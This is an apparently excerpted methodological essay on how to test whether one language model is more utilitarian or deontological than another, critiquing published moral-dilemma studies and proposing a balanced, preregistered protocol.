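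The program should use the same draw of dilemmas for both models. The dilemmas differ so much that each model's average may be very uncertain, even when one model scores slightly higher on nearly all of them. Comparing two separate intervals would hide that difference.

A confidence interval computed by resampling only the dilemmas treats their wordings as fixed. A researcher who wants to generalize beyond the wordings tested has to resample those too, and needs more than three or four wordings for the result to be very informative.

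### Applying the test to "Right vs. Right"

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas and reported that larger models tend to support a deontological perspective. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, which set truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

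The study made several of the right checks. For each dilemma, it asked which action the model would choose and whether the first action was better than the second, and it put each question with the actions in both orders. It described the models' values using only dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer all four times, and it excluded nine models that were too rarely consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer on 96.1% of dilemmas when only the order changed in the direct question, and on 82.7% across all four forms. The remaining models preferred truth to loyalty 93% of the time and the long term to the short term 84% of the time.

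The claim about deontology comes from a different test. Yuan and colleagues added a bad consequence to the action the model had chosen and a good one to the alternative, then counted how often the model switched. GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of cases. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 switched in 9% to 10%, Mistral 7B in 21.0% and Qwen2 7B in 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues interpret a low rate as adherence to principle regardless of the outcome.

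A low switching rate has other possible causes. A model that always chose "Action A" would never switch, so it would be classified as the most deontological. A utilitarian might also keep its original choice because the consequences already implied by the story outweigh the added ones. The models preferred the community to the individual 72% of the time, and a utilitarian could well make and keep that choice. In the case of the unfaithful brother, honesty and loyalty are both duties, so a deontologist could choose either action.

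A high switch rate is also ambiguous, because unstable models switch for any reason. Yuan and colleagues ran the consequence test only on the direct question, and they report no control that added morally irrelevant text. Their order test gives some idea of what such a control might show. Reversing the options changed Llama 3 70B's choice on 8.3% of dilemmas, almost as many as the consequences did. They left Qwen2 7B and eight other models out of the analysis of values for inconsistency, yet Qwen2 7B's 31.9% switch rate is the most striking evidence that small models follow consequences. About a fifth of Mistral 7B's replies were invalid.

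Another of the study's results counts against the deontological reading. When the prompt stated that the other value was more important, GPT-4o switched in 71.0% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1%. The models may have switched to comply with the user, but a firm commitment to a moral rule should have made them switch less often.

The large number of dilemmas does not make up for the missing controls. An interval computed over the dilemmas would probably be narrow, but it would show only how precisely the switching rate was estimated, not what the rate measures. Yuan and colleagues also used temperature 0, so the results don't show how strongly a model favoured its choice. The direction of one finding is unclear, because the 68.49% preference is for mercy over justice in the results section but for justice in the summary. The study supports the claim that several large models changed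 their choices less often than some small ones when the consequences opposed those choices, but it does not show that larger models are more deontological.

### Do the choices form an order?

A model can give stable answers to every question and still make choices that no set of priorities could produce. For example, it might judge cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than cruelty. These answers fit no ranking from worst to mildest, because choices that fit a ranking must be transitive: if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z.

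Wasson and colleagues tested this with their comparisons of moral violations. The seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs. A set is one model's choices on all 21 pairs, for one level of severity and one printed order, and the five models produced 60 sets. Because a model's choice is a probability, the researchers used three definitions of a transitive set. The last column of the table shows the results when they first averaged each model's twelve sets.

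| Test | What the probabilities must fit | Sets that passed | Models that passed after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| High certainty | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| Random utility | A mixture of rankings, with one drawn for each choice | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

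The first and third tests can give different results. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time, its judgments pass the weak utility test. They fail the random utility test because every ranking in the mixture would have to rank x as worse than z.

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak utility test in ten of its twelve sets and the high certainty test in six. DeepSeek passed the weak utility test in nine sets but the high certainty test in none, so its choices often fit a ranking, but only loosely. The overall pass rate on the weakest test was 60%, far above chance. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive, so the models' choices reflected some underlying order.

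A model can give transitive answers without having moral priorities. If the pairs in a set follow one fixed sequence, a model that always picks the first violation will pass all three tests, but its ranking will flip when the order is reversed. A transitive set is therefore evidence of moral priorities only if the ranking stays the same when the order is reversed, which seldom happened (see the earlier section on order and labels). Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient.

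Averaging can also make inconsistent choices look consistent. Gemini failed the random utility test in all twelve sets but passed it after averaging. Conflicting choices tend to average to probabilities near 50%, and an even mixture of all possible rankings gives exactly 50% on every pair, so the average can pass because the disagreements have cancelled. A study should run the test on each set before pooling them.

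The simplest consistency test for sacrificial dilemmas varies the number of people saved. If a model endorses killing one person to save five, it should also endorse killing one to save ten when nothing else changes. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second has no consistent threshold for the number of lives saved, so a researcher can't use a threshold to rank it as more or less utilitarian than another model.

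Wasson and colleagues did not show that the models interpret each vignette as violating the intended value. The violations within a set also differed in severity, and human raters always judged the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts, so the models' apparent ranking of values may partly be a ranking of severity. Wasson and colleagues connect this to a wider problem of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues examine in *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of language-model benchmarks.

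### How often studies make these checks

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The table gives some counts from their review.

| Feature | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compares answers with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Addresses how the framing affects answers | 45 | 65% |
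| Uses artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Asks for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeats | 28 | 41% |

The 65% offers limited reassurance because "addresses" covers anything from varying the order of questions to comparing long and short prompts. A paper could count without balancing order, labels and polarity. The searches also ended in July 2025, before Huang's crossed design appeared.

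Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to verdicts and more to the quality of reasoning. They also object to comparing answers with a "ground truth", since reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. The second objection does not apply to a study that only ranks models by their answers, because such a study does not need a correct answer, though it does need a defensible rule for which answer counts as utilitarian.

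In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. In their abstract, they recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. UAB, a co-author's university, reports that they consider competence likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

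The percentage of utilitarian answers a model gives describes its performance. A researcher who says the model gives those answers because more people would live is making a claim about its competence, and has to test it by changing the number of lives while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### A minimum protocol

A modest study could use 20 dilemmas, 2 polarities, 2 printed orders, 2 assignments of the letters, 3 wordings and 10 repeats:

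20 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 4,800 calls per model.

The eight combinations of polarity, order and letters cancel the response biases described in earlier sections. At 300 tokens per prompt, 4,800 calls use about 1.4 million input tokens for each model, plus output tokens for the replies and any reasoning. For comparison, Huang made about 59,000 calls per configuration.

Ten repeats are a poor use of those calls if the aim is to compare models. The table shows four ways to spend 4,800 calls, using the same invented variances as before. The last column gives the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order when their true difference is 10 points.

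| Dilemmas | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 9.7 points | 15% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 8.5 points | 12% |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 points | 5% |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 points | 3% |

The third design seems the best compromise, because with two repeats a researcher can still estimate how much the replies to one prompt vary. All four designs rely on typical dilemmas and wordings, so ten near-copies of one trolley case would not count as ten dilemmas.

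The study also needs a second question format, to test whether the ranking depends on having models choose between listed answers. With 30 dilemmas, asking each of Huang's 24 versions of the rating question once per dilemma would add 720 calls, and asking for ten free-text decisions per dilemma would add 300. A few questions with obvious answers would show whether a model understood each format.

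Researchers should preregister their plan by publishing it before they collect data. Himmelreich, who did not preregister his own study, recommends this because small changes to a prompt can swing the results and researchers may report the version they like best. Given the variances above, if two models are equally utilitarian on average and a researcher tries five wordings, the wording most favourable to the first model will put it ahead by about 16 points on average, even with unlimited dilemmas and replies and no other interactions.

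The study's plan should list the dilemmas and specify which choice in each counts as utilitarian. It should include the full text of every wording and the reasons for thinking they all present the same moral question. It should also set out how refusals and unreadable replies will be handled, which comparison between models is the main one, and the smallest difference the researchers would consider important.

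A study should report the difference between the models for every wording and format, with a confidence interval computed by resampling both dilemmas and wordings. It should list refusal rates next to the scores, along with worst-case bounds on how much the refusals could change those scores. Because hosted models can change over time, the researchers should record the model version, settings, dates and system fingerprint, and how much reasoning the model actually produced.

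A researcher has good grounds to call one model more utilitarian, in the descriptive sense, if the interval excludes zero, the same model leads in nearly all the wordings, the second format gives the same ranking, and refusals could not reverse that ranking. If the interval excludes zero but the ranking changes with the format, the claim should name the format.

### Does this ask too much?

People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments showing both effects, and others in which people's preferences about sacrificial dilemmas reversed when the question was asked in a different way. They say it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models than in people. If we still describe people as more or less utilitarian, it seems unfair to require that a model's judgments never shift.

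A study must show that the gap between two models' scores is large compared with any difference in how rewording shifts them. The scores themselves can change with the wording. A wording that shifts every model's score by the same amount leaves the gaps unchanged, and a model with a 30-point lead can shift by 10 points and still be ahead.

Researchers also have reason to be stricter with models than with people. A psychologist can give half the participants one order and half the other, and the participants' individual habits will partly cancel. But a thousand replies from one model come from a single respondent, so a habit affects all of them in the same direction. Human studies that compare two individuals need balanced designs for the same reason.

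### Is there anything stable to measure?

The more serious objection is that a model may have no moral disposition at all. Himmelreich describes an "eliminativist" reading, on which models construct their answers in context and different prompts activate different ways of reasoning. He treats a stable disposition as a hypothesis that consistent answers across wordings would support, and says his data can't settle whether one exists.

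On the eliminativist reading, averaging over wordings makes no sense, because the wordings are not imperfect measures of a single quantity. The average would depend on which wordings the researcher happened to include.

The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4o's trolley answers, which ranged from 14% to 100% "yes", fit the eliminativist reading well. Huang's results fit it less well, because separate conversations in three formats produced similar orderings of the dilemmas. This would be a surprising coincidence if each prompt created a new outlook. But the similar orderings could also come from features of the dilemmas that any model trained on human text would pick up, such as how shocking the act sounds. In that case, the answers would follow a stable pattern without reflecting a moral outlook.

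A model might also draw on several outlooks. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues want widely used models to accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. The random utility test checks for a simple version of this, in which a model's choices come from a mixture of complete rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so even this looser description fails for most sets.

The objection that models lack stable dispositions is a reason to run the protocol, which can test it. If models have stable dispositions, the differences between them should persist as the researcher adds wordings and formats. If they don't, interactions between model and prompt should dominate and the ranking should keep changing. Even then, a study can report which model more often recommends the sacrifice in response to a particular prompt, which would help someone who plans to deploy a model with that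 prompt.
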